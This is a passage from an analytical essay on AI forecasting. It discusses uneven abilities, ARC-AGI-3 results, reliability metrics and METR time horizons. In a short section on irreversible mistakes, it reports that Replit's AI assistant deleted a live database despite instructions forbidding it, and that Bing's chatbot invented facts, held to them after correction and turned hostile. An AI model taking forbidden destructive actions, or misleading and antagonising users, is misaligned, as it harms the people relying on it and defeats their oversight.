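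The survey mostly covers older models, such as GPT-4 and o1-mini, and this weakness can shrink quickly. In the planning tests with disguised names, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost far fewer tasks than GPT-5. Sensitivity to wording is also different from giving inconsistent answers to an identically worded question, which is a matter of reliability.

### Why a good average can hide local failures

The idea of a jagged frontier comes from a 2023 field experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants access to AI. The AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that appeared similar. The experiment measured consultants working with AI, not AI working alone. The consultants must sometimes have relied on the AI when they would have done better without it, so they could not reliably tell which tasks it would help with.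 Andrej Karpathy, one of the founders of OpenAI, later popularised the phrase "jagged intelligence".

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) offers an economic model of how such failures can coexist with a high average. He compares the range of possible tasks to a river and an AI model's knowledge to pylons supporting a bridge across it. Between two pylons, the AI model must infer an answer from the knowledge on either side. The planks sag more on a longer span, which represents less reliable answers.

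People meet a model's weak areas more often than a simple count of those areas suggests, because large gaps in ability contain more tasks than small ones. This is an example of the inspection paradox, which also applies to the spans of a bridge. Suppose a bridge has one span of 2 metres and one of 8. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge walks 20% of the distance on the short span and 80% on the long one. The average span weighted by distance walked is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

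In the full model, tasks lie along a line, the pylons fall at random, and the correct answer drifts unpredictably from one task to the next. For a task at distance d from one end of a gap of length X, the expected squared error of the best possible guess is

error = d × (X − d) / X

In a gap of length X, the error is zero at a pylon, reaches X/4 in the middle, and averages X/6. If the average gap has length G, a randomly chosen task falls in a gap 2G long on average. Its expected error is therefore G/3, twice the G/6 an evaluator would get by assuming the task falls in a gap of average length.

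A benchmark that sampled tasks in the same proportions as real use would measure a model's average performance correctly, but users still could not tell from it whether the model would be reliable on their next task. Gans treats this as the main problem for users, because if they knew where the model was reliable, they would use it there and avoid the tasks where it was not.

Better models do not necessarily have more even abilities. If an improvement halves a model's error rate on every task, the ratio between its error rates on weak and strong tasks stays the same. A model could therefore remain just as uneven and eventually outperform people even on its weakest tasks, so unevenness alone does not show that a system is far from human level.

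The model also suggests why developers might leave large gaps open. A single new pylon in the middle of the 8-metre span cuts the average span underfoot from 6.8 to 3.6 metres, while one in the middle of the 2-metre span cuts it only to 6.6. Either choice reduces the simple average from 5 to about 3.3 metres, so both choices score the same on a benchmark that gives every gap equal weight.

Letting a model reason for longer may help most where the model is weakest. Gans assumes that reasoning supplies a second, independent estimate of the answer. If that estimate has an error of 1, combining the two reduces an original error of 0.1 only to about 0.09, but reduces an error of 10 to about 0.91, and the combined error always stays below 1. Gans acknowledges that this result depends on his assumption, because reasoning that cut all errors by the same proportion would leave the unevenness unchanged.

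Gans's paper is theoretical and does not measure any real system. Its most doubtful assumption is probably that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. People often ask about things others have already written about, where the pylons are likely to be close together, so users may encounter the long spans less often than the model implies.

### An experiment on the source of the gaps

Gans takes the gaps as given. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) looked for their origin by training very small neural networks on a game for which he could calculate every correct answer.

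In each round, the network sees four weights go into five slots. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weight in each slot. The upper layer is to predict the type of the next board, which depends only on the total in slot 1. The next board is low if that total is 12 units or less, high if it is 24 or more, and neutral otherwise.

A high board turns on a hidden switch, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. When the switch is on, the next board is high with probability 1/2 and low with probability 1/4. When it is off, these two probabilities swap. The correct prediction after a neutral board therefore depends on the boards before it, so the network has to track the switch's state as well as add.

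Tsiokos trained some networks only on the predictions. Their average error in ordinary play was tiny, but on sequences he had constructed to test memory, such as a high board followed by several neutral ones, their worst predictions were off by about 0.25. That is as large as the difference between the correct probabilities with the switch on and off.

He also tested what the networks had learned about the totals with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a quantity from a network's internal activity. After training, the probe read the slot 1 total correctly on 97–98% of boards. For the other slots, whose totals were never needed for the predictions, its accuracy fell from 24–37% before training to 5–10%. The networks had learned the lower layer unevenly, depending on which parts the upper layer required.

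Even in slot 1, knowledge of the totals was unreliable near the cutoffs, where precision mattered most. In a later set of three networks, 433 of the 473 misclassified boards had totals at or next to a cutoff, although such boards make up less than 4% of all possible boards.

Gaps in training are part of the explanation. Eight neutral boards in a row follow a given board only about once in 65,000 tries, so a network rarely has to remember the switch for that long. When Tsiokos added long sequences to the training, the errors on them seemed to shrink, but none of the nine networks met all his criteria.

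Other experiments kept the training data the same and changed how the networks used the totals. Some networks had learned to output the totals without using that output in their predictions. Connecting it to the predictions cut the number of misread boards in three networks from 331, 725 and 637 to 117, 43 and 39. Networks misread at most 2 boards when they received the exact totals with a separate input for each possible value, but between 10 and 317 when they received the same totals as ordinary numbers.

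Further training could also destroy knowledge. Tsiokos took a network that added perfectly and trained it on the predictions alone. After one update, three versions got 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test cases right. With much smaller updates, they still got nearly all of them right. An ability can be missing from a network's answers because the network never learned it, does not use it, receives the problem in an awkward form or has lost the ability. Tsiokos concludes that gaps in coverage alone cannot explain these effects.

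The networks had about 40,000 adjustable weights each, far fewer than any leading language model, and he usually trained only three per condition. Some failures remained unexplained even when he supplied the exact totals. The results show that these causes are possible, but not how much each contributes to the unevenness of GPT-6 Astra or any other large model.

### Missing abilities

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) suggests that some gaps in AI performance come from mental abilities that leave little trace in text. Books and web pages record what people concluded, but seldom how they noticed a mistake or decided to give up on a plan. The poorly recorded abilities the paper lists include monitoring one's own thinking, switching strategies, learning throughout life, thinking of new explanations, common sense and understanding other people. It compares these to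 dark matter, which astronomers can't see but can detect by its effects.

Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models of late 2025 to write a small web application for practising chess endings in which White can checkmate in one move. The models could program a board with draggable pieces, which is difficult for a beginner, but the chess positions were usually invalid. In one, Black was already in check with White to move. When they gave a coding agent repeated feedback, it kept trying the same approach, although it had already loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions.

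They also classified 37 benchmarks that three developers had used to present new models. Hardly any tested the abilities on their list, so a model could lack them without losing many points. A language model did the classifying, so the exact proportions are uncertain. To give models these abilities, they propose training them on records of human thinking, including eye movements, brain activity and people thinking aloud.

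The proposal plausibly explains why the gaps fall where they do, but scarce training data and missing tests usually occur together, and the survey cannot separate their effects. It is also unclear whether the remedy is necessary. Mineault and colleagues' paper, published in August 2026, cited the ARC-AGI puzzles as evidence that models handle unfamiliar rules badly, but a month later GPT-6 Astra did very well on the latest version.

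### Physical tasks

The gap between software and robots is much wider. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026). A language model can explain how to load a dishwasher, but a robot has to see the plates, grip them and recover when one slips.

This does not directly contradict premise 3, because human-level AI here means the ability to do intellectual work, and a robot may fail because of its hands or sensors. But the premise alone cannot support a forecast that machines will soon replace builders and nurses. That forecast needs evidence about physical work, however broad language models become.

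### ARC-AGI-3

Some gaps in ability close quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small video games without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and they tried to make every game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

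*Schema* (2026), a paper on a system for learning such games, lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for the organisers' own tests and 55 private ones for competitions. The score depends on how many levels a player completes and how many actions the player needs. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a system that uses twice as many actions as the human baseline keeps 25% of the credit. A system can therefore finish a level and still score badly because it used too many actions.

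People can solve all the games. In March 2026 the best AI score was 0.50%, as the foundation later recalculated it. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

Astra plays the same games in both set-ups, but they retain information differently. In the standard set-up, used for every developer's models, Astra carries forward only the written notes it selects. The other uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can continue them.

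| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | With OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Context management mattered more than the reasoning effort setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better with OpenAI's context management and reasoning effort set to none than with the standard set-up and maximum effort. It also corrects a widespread comparison, made in TNW's own coverage too, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had used the standard set-up, with which Astra scored 62.7%.

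The standard figures are the right measure of progress between models. For premise 3, there is a good case for using the 99.9% figure, because OpenAI's context management is part of the system and nobody has to adapt it to each game. Human players also remember their thoughts from one move to the next. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up, with no help beyond its own notes.

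Astra also learned from few actions. With OpenAI's context management and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using actions more efficiently than AI.

### General ability or targeted training

One explanation for the rise is that Astra has a general ability to learn unfamiliar rules. The semi-private games were not available for training, and the instructions did not reveal the goals. Astra wrote its own compact notation for the objects, rules and plans in a game. In a statement OpenAI published, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called the result "a meaningful step change", both in solving new environments and in how efficiently the model learns to solve them. If he is right, gaps in Astra's abilities that nobody has tested should be shrinking too.

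The other explanation is that developers closed the gap by training models on similar games. They could do this without the secret games by studying the public ones, having a model generate thousands more like them, and training on the successful attempts. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with the two earlier versions of the test, intentionally or not. While solving one puzzle, Gemini 3 used the correct colour names for ARC's number codes, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This suggests that its training data contained many ARC puzzles.

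In its March paper, the foundation objected to the term "jagged intelligence". It argued that reasoning models still depended on training for particular tasks and could automate a field only if they had enough knowledge of it and an exact way to check answers. On this view, models would be strong where someone had collected data and built a checker, so unevenness would be normal and each new field would need its own investment.

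ARC-AGI-3 alone is not enough to decide between these explanations. Its games are better protected than the earlier puzzles because each has its own rules and goal. But the games share a format, and all have deterministic rules and a closed goal, so they meet three of the four conditions for a closed domain. They do not meet the fourth, a prepared representation, because the player sees only coloured cells and has to work out which of them form an object.

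Both explanations may be partly true, since training on thousands of varied games might teach a model to explore unfamiliar rules in general. To test how general Astra's ability is, researchers would need tasks that require the same exploration but look nothing like ARC games, in a format its developers had not seen. Doing well on those tasks would be strong evidence of general ability, but if Astra fell back to a few per cent, targeted training would be the better explanation.

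Under either explanation, a low score in 2026 is weak evidence that a gap will last. The explanations differ most on gaps nobody has measured, because developers cannot deliberately train away a weakness they have not noticed.

### Whether people are just as uneven

Defenders can answer that people are uneven too. A good lawyer may be unable to read a circuit diagram, and hardly anyone can multiply two six-digit numbers mentally. The usual definition of jaggedness obscures this because it uses human abilities as the standard, and people have no gaps when measured against themselves. If a computer were the standard, people would have an enormous gap in arithmetic.

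People also have uneven abilities, which is a fair answer to anyone who says that a system with uneven abilities cannot be intelligent. This comparison is less useful for forecasting human-level AI. If a lawyer cannot read circuit diagrams, other people can still build circuits, but one missing ability may keep an AI system from taking over the lawyer's job.

People are also sensitive to wording, and choose differently when the same options are described as gains or as losses. Song and colleagues attribute some of the models' biases to the human writing they learned from. But models have also failed slightly altered versions of tests that young children pass, so copying human faults does not fully explain their sensitivity.

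People's failures are usually easier to predict than a model's. Someone who passes a difficult accounting exam can almost certainly add up a restaurant bill, whereas a model that can program a chess board may put impossible positions on it. Gans accepts that people are imperfect but says that AI's faults are more local and hidden. Margondai and colleagues add that human experts typically know the limits of their competence better than current models do. They cite studies of overconfident models, but no comparable measurement of experts.

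People also compensate for their weaknesses. Mineault and colleagues give the example of a student who procrastinates, gets a bad mark and works harder. Other people avoid tasks they are bad at or ask a colleague. An organisation's abilities can therefore be much more even than those of any one member, if its members have different weaknesses. Running a thousand copies of one model does not help in the same way, because they all have the same weaknesses.

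Combining different models might help. In the experiment on scientific ideas, Mathur and colleagues combined several models, and the combinations produced more ideas than any single model. Such a combination can still count as one system for premise 3 if it runs without a person choosing a model for each question.

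## Reliability over repeated and long tasks

A system can do well in many fields and still be unreliable in each of them. Critics raise this as an objection to premise 3, separate from the objection about uneven abilities. Uneven abilities are differences in performance between tasks, whereas reliability is how consistently a system succeeds when someone repeats, rewords or lengthens the same task. A translation program that gets four in five contracts right does well on average, but a law firm that cannot tell which translations are wrong has to check all of them.

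### One success in eight attempts, or eight

Researchers measure success over repeated attempts in two ways. One measure, usually written pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. The other, written pass^k, is the chance of success in all k. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

success every time = p^k

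A model that succeeds on 80% of attempts has a better than 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts, but only about a 17% chance of succeeding all eight times. A developer could therefore cite the first figure to advertise the model as almost infallible, while a dissatisfied customer could cite the second to say that it usually fails at least one of every eight jobs.

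The right measure of reliability depends on whether anyone can recognise a success. Lean's kernel rejects every faulty proof, so a mathematician needs only one good attempt. A few of GPT-6 Astra's solutions to Erdős's problems came about this way, alongside failed attempts at the same problems. An airline's chatbot has no such check, and each customer gets only one answer, so the airline needs every answer to be right.

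An average success rate also hides how failures are distributed across tasks. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5 in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each of the remaining tasks, its average was 50%. Over eight attempts at each task, it would then solve about 67% of the tasks at least once and about 33% every time. A model with a 50% chance on every task would have the same average, but it would solve 99.6% of the tasks at least once and 0.4% every time.

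GPT-5's pattern is better for a user who can learn which tasks to avoid, but worse for one who hopes to succeed by retrying, because the model fails a third of the tasks no matter how many attempts it gets.

### Small errors over many steps

The formula for succeeding on every repeated attempt also applies to the steps of one long task, as in Lawsen's calculation for long puzzle answers. If each step has an independent chance p of being correct and a single mistake ruins the result, the chance of completing n steps correctly is pⁿ.

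| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting a model's per-step error rate to a tenth lets it handle tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success, and halving the rate roughly doubles the length. On ten-step tasks, a model that gets 99% of steps right would be hard to tell apart from one that gets 99.9% right. On 1,000-step tasks, the first would almost never finish, while the second would finish more than a third of the time.

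This calculation assumes that the first mistake makes the whole task fail, which is often wrong. Programmers often make mistakes, run their tests and fix what the tests reveal. If a model working at 99% per step notices and repairs nine in ten of its errors, it behaves like one working at 99.9%, and its chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. Its success then depends on the rate of errors that it misses or cannot undo. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper in which METR introduced its measure of task length, attributes the models' progress mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

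An AI system can't recover from a mistake that can't be reversed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Mistakes can also cause further mistakes, and then even the simple formula is too optimistic. In long conversations, the 2023 preview of Microsoft's Bing chatbot invented facts, stuck to them after users corrected it, and sometimes became hostile. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length.

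### Reliability rose less than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton wanted to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people, and devised twelve metrics for AI agents. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

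The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA's questions require browsing the web, handling files and combining several steps, and the researchers used 165 of them. In τ-bench, the model acts as an airline's customer service agent, which talks to simulated customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the remaining 24.

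| Dimension | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Modest at best for every model, and small models often matched or beat large ones |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but rewording still hurt many of them |
| Predictability | Asked each model how confident it was | Recent models judged their average success better, but on GAIA were no better at telling their successes from their failures |
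| Safety | Had another model look for broken rules | Recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the commonest fault |

The researchers switched off randomness in the models' choice of words wherever the settings allowed. Results still varied from run to run, partly because a busy server rounds its calculations slightly differently. The models tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.

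Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the 24 months. The overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench may be easier for models to handle consistently because it has a small set of structured actions, whereas on the open web a model can go wrong in many more ways.

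The outcome consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes in five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. A model that improves from one success in five to four in five therefore still scores 0.36, although its chance of five successes in a row has risen from about 0.03% to 33%. The score is designed this way to separate reliability from accuracy. People who use the newer models do get right answers more dependably than before, but the remaining failures are, disappointingly, nearly as erratic as the old ones.

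Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from capability unless a model never fails. Of two models with the same accuracy, one may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its users can identify and guard against, while the other fails on a different set each time.

The study used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do. Each model ran with only one set of supporting software per benchmark, and the newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than GPT-6 Astra. The result is still evidence against assuming that models automatically become more dependable as their scores rise.

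### METR's time horizons

METR measures task length by the time a skilled person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the time horizon does not measure how long the model works.

METR times people with about five years' relevant experience on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and then gives the same tasks to the models. For each model it fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

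chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 80%.

A model's 80% horizon can be much shorter than its 50% horizon. In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Requiring success four times in five instead of one in two shortened the task from at least two working days to less than half of one. Extending the same curve to 99% would give a horizon of only a few minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken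 tasks would distort the result.

The ratio also gives a rough test of the compounding model. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, the 50% horizon would be ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1, times the 80% horizon. For Mythos Preview, it was at least 5.2 times the 80% horizon. The success rate therefore falls more slowly with task length than simple compounding implies, which would make sense if some short tasks are hard for the model and some long ones are easy.

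Part of that difference may come from errors in the human times. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) found that about four in five human timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Such noise flattens the curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. METR's tentative correction for the leading models of March lowers the 50% figure by about 30% and raises the 80% figure by about 20%. Applied to the Mythos figures, that would reduce the ratio from 5.2 to about 3, close to what simple compounding predicts. However, the correction is too uncertain, and the 16-hour figure too imprecise, for the result to favor either account of the failures.

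METR also warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used in May, which had only about 230 tasks and none over 30 hours. Its estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because that removed a handful of tasks on which it had done very well.

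Careless mistakes on easy tasks can raise a model's 50% horizon. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The mistakes had flattened the fitted curve, which kept it higher on long tasks. The same change nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours. The 80% horizon is therefore the better measure of dependability, since it at least rises when a model stops making careless mistakes.

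Two outside analyses from late 2026 reach similar conclusions about how far the measure can be relied on. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the growth rate changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This similarity in difficulty also conflicts with simple compounding, since a half-hour task normally has many more steps than a two-minute one.

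METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (published 20 November 2026), presents the update and states that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that the models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

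### Dependability in paid work

The tasks with known human times are more clearly defined than most jobs, with complete instructions and a program that scores the result. METR reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Records from inside AI companies offer a rougher but more realistic test.

OpenAI and Google have both published how often AI agents succeed at requests from the companies' own staff, grouped by how long a person would need. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam calculates from these records that the agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about 12 times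 the OpenAI figure and 21 times the Google one. Naam gets ratios of 33 and 41 because he compares the records with an estimate of what the newest models would score on METR's tasks.

Much of the gap may come from using different human baselines. METR times people who, like new hires, have never seen the project, and Naam notes that someone who knows the work could be up to ten times faster. At that rate, a three-hour METR task would take an insider about 18 minutes, which is close to the OpenAI figure. But ten times is the upper end of the estimate, and OpenAI's agents in the autumn should have been stronger than a model from the spring. Benchmark horizons therefore seem to overstate dependable performance at work, though probably by less than Naam's largest ratios.

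He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. This slower growth is harder to explain by differences in how the two measure time, which would lower every month's figure by about the same proportion. It could still reflect staff giving the agents harder work as the agents improve.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests otherwise. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes an 11-week investigation by METR, which found that the company made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. These are self-reports, and Naam complains that Anthropic made METR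 redact its most compelling evidence. He also cites two economists who think increased spending explains much of the speed-up, though they leave open how much came from AI.

The two sets of findings are compatible because human researchers at Anthropic remained in control and used the models largely as assistants. An assistant that fails one time in five can save a lot of time if its user notices the failures quickly. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Large productivity gains are therefore weak evidence that the models could work without people checking them.

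### Failures outside a domain and inside it

The programs of the 1950s and 1960s failed completely outside their domains. SHRDLU stopped at any word missing from its dictionary, and the General Problem Solver could not start a new puzzle until someone encoded it. These failures were at least obvious, since a user who asked SHRDLU about the price of flour learned immediately that it could not help.

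Early AI programs also failed inside their domains. SHRDLU was more fragile than its published dialogue suggested, and the Logic Theorist failed to prove 14 of the 52 theorems it attempted. If its programmers had run it again with the same earlier theorems and the same limits, it would presumably have failed on the same 14. That would give it a perfect score for consistency of outcome on Rabanser and colleagues' metric, which is a good reason not to treat consistency as a measure of intelligence.

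Current models attempt nearly any task, and their failures often look like their successes. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a reduced fare for a family funeral after he had travelled. He bought a full-price ticket on that advice, and the airline refused the refund because its policy did not allow one. The airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but it lost and had to pay damages. Most early programs would have stopped when they reached a word they didn't know, such as "bereavement". ELIZA was an exception because it also replied to everything, but people would not have relied on its replies to book a flight.

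Occasional failures are also easier to remedy. When a current model fails at something it can sometimes do, the user can rerun it, reword the request, or have a program or a colleague check the answer. Nobody has to rebuild the model, which supports the weaker claim in premise 4, that breadth removes the cause of the earlier failure.

However, the early programs had an advantage, because a chemist using DENDRAL knew roughly which problems it was built for and could rely on it there. Broad systems have no such boundary, so their users have to find out task by task what they can depend on. Unreliability is a new obstacle more than a return of the early programs' narrowness, and the history of toy domains contains little evidence about how long it will last.

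### A matter of degree or a missing ability

If unreliability is a matter of degree, researchers can measure it as it declines, but it may persist despite better scores on other tests if it comes from an ability that the models lack.

The argument that unreliability on long tasks is a matter of degree starts with how errors compound. A steady fall in the rate of uncorrected errors is enough to make the length of task a model can finish grow exponentially, without any new ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) fits this account, noting that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skill or knowledge for single steps. People also make careless mistakes on trivial tasks, at a rate of roughly one in 200 to one in 100 according to research that METR cites, and nobody infers that they lack an ability.

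The 80% horizon has grown along with the 50% horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. If both keep growing at that rate with a fivefold gap between them, models will reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length about ten months after they reach 50%. METR expects a similar trend at higher levels of reliability but has not measured them.

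At the same rate, the 80% horizon would grow from about three hours to eight in roughly six months, but forecasters are more cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey from April to May 2026, the median expert gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) by 2028. They may have been too slow to update, since Mythos Preview reached three hours during the survey, when the typical forecast for the whole of 2026 was between three and four.

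The argument that AI lacks a particular ability rests on the kinds of failure that have not become less common. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks whose length it could handle on average, and a lower rate of random error would not have helped. Some of those tasks may have needed knowledge that a later model has, so these failures show that abilities were missing in 2025, but not that one particular ability is still missing.

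Self-monitoring is a better candidate. Suppose a model solves seven of ten tasks and reports 70% confidence on each. Its confidence matches its average success but doesn't help identify the three wrong answers. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models had become much better at judging their average success. But on GAIA, they had not become noticeably better at giving their right answers more confidence than their wrong ones, and some of the latest were worse. Without that ability, a model cannot tell when to check an answer or ask for help, as a person can when an answer seems doubtful.

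Limited memory may also make models less reliable on repeated tasks. A model that cannot store new long-term memories may send the same wrong refund every week unless someone changes its instructions or gives it a record of what happened.

The occasional slips seem to be a matter of degree, and they account for much of the gap between an 80% horizon and a 50% one. It is harder to tell whether weak self-monitoring is also a matter of degree or a missing ability. Recent models got better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, so the ability does not seem wholly absent. But customers' replies on τ-bench may hint that something has gone wrong, and self-monitoring may depend on such feedback, which open-ended work often lacks. The weak results in METR's judgement tasks would fit that explanation. The most useful evidence would come from a newer model that solved far more of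 GAIA. If it still could not pick out its own wrong answers, the case for a missing ability would be much stronger.

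## What breadth is worth as evidence in a forecast

The weak form of premise 4 in the argument from breadth is that breadth removes one known cause of the earlier failure. The strong form is that breadth shows human-level AI is near. Defending a short forecast requires the strong form, because the weak form is compatible with any arrival date.

### What the weak form needs

Breadth removes the old cause only if today's systems have overcome the difficulties that kept the early programs narrow. They have clearly made progress on one of these, since a language model can take on a new problem described in ordinary words, whereas someone had to encode every problem for the General Problem Solver. Progress on everyday knowledge is less clear, because a model may answer well when its training text covers a similar situation and badly when it doesn't.

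The programs and the forecasts also failed for different reasons. The programs did not extend beyond toy domains because of the combinatorial explosion, missing knowledge and hand-written representations. The forecasts were wrong because Simon, Minsky and others did not foresee these difficulties, or thought them small. Breadth may solve the programs' problem without making forecasters any better at foreseeing difficulties. Today's forecasters know about the old obstacles, but they could overlook a new one as their predecessors did.

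The weak form still matters because a sceptic who argues only that people made the same promises in 1957 now has to explain what the two situations have in common.

### Breadth and the first-step fallacy

The strong form needs an account of what remains to be done and how long it will take. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed four mistaken assumptions behind overconfident forecasts. One, the first-step fallacy, is that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that success at one task counts as progress towards success at all of them. Her examples were Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, and OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, each of which people had described as a step towards something much bigger. She thought the obstacle on this supposed continuum had always been giving machines common sense.

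GPT-3 now looks like an awkward example, because OpenAI's later models grew out of it and work in many fields, while Deep Blue led to little outside chess. So one of Mitchell's three systems was a step towards breadth. The two sides dispute whether it was also a step towards human-level AI.

Mitchell's argument is about narrow successes, while defenders of today's forecasts start from broad ones. They still commit the same fallacy if they infer "it will soon do everything" directly from "it does many things". They avoid it if they can explain what is missing and why more of the same work will supply it, as people could with chess.

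*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability as unsolved, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. That claim is too strong, because GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than the human baseline on nearly every level, which is at least some progress on data efficiency. But the list is useful to both sides, because the strong form needs an argument for each item. Breadth provides no such argument for continual learning, where GPT-5 scored zero, because a system can answer questions in fifty fields and still remember none of its conversations.

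### The ladder of generality

*AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) describes progress in computing as a "ladder of generality". Each rung is a technique that builds on the ones below it and reduces the effort it takes to get a computer to do a new task. With machine learning, for instance, programmers no longer had to work out the logic of each task, although they still had to collect training examples.

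| Technique | What people supply to get a translator |
|---|---|
| A programmable computer | A dictionary and hand-written rules |
| Machine learning | Many sentences paired with their translations |
| A large language model | A request in ordinary words |

Breadth, in the sense of premise 3, is close to height on this ladder, since both depend on how much one system can do without anyone rebuilding it. The strong form adds that the top is near, and Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that people can judge this from their current rung. The pioneers of the 1950s thought that AI required hardware and software, so they felt close to the goal once they had programmable machines. The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop hoped for significant progress from ten people in two months. Researchers have since climbed many rungs, and some again think one step remains, such as more computing power, better agents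 or learning from fewer examples.

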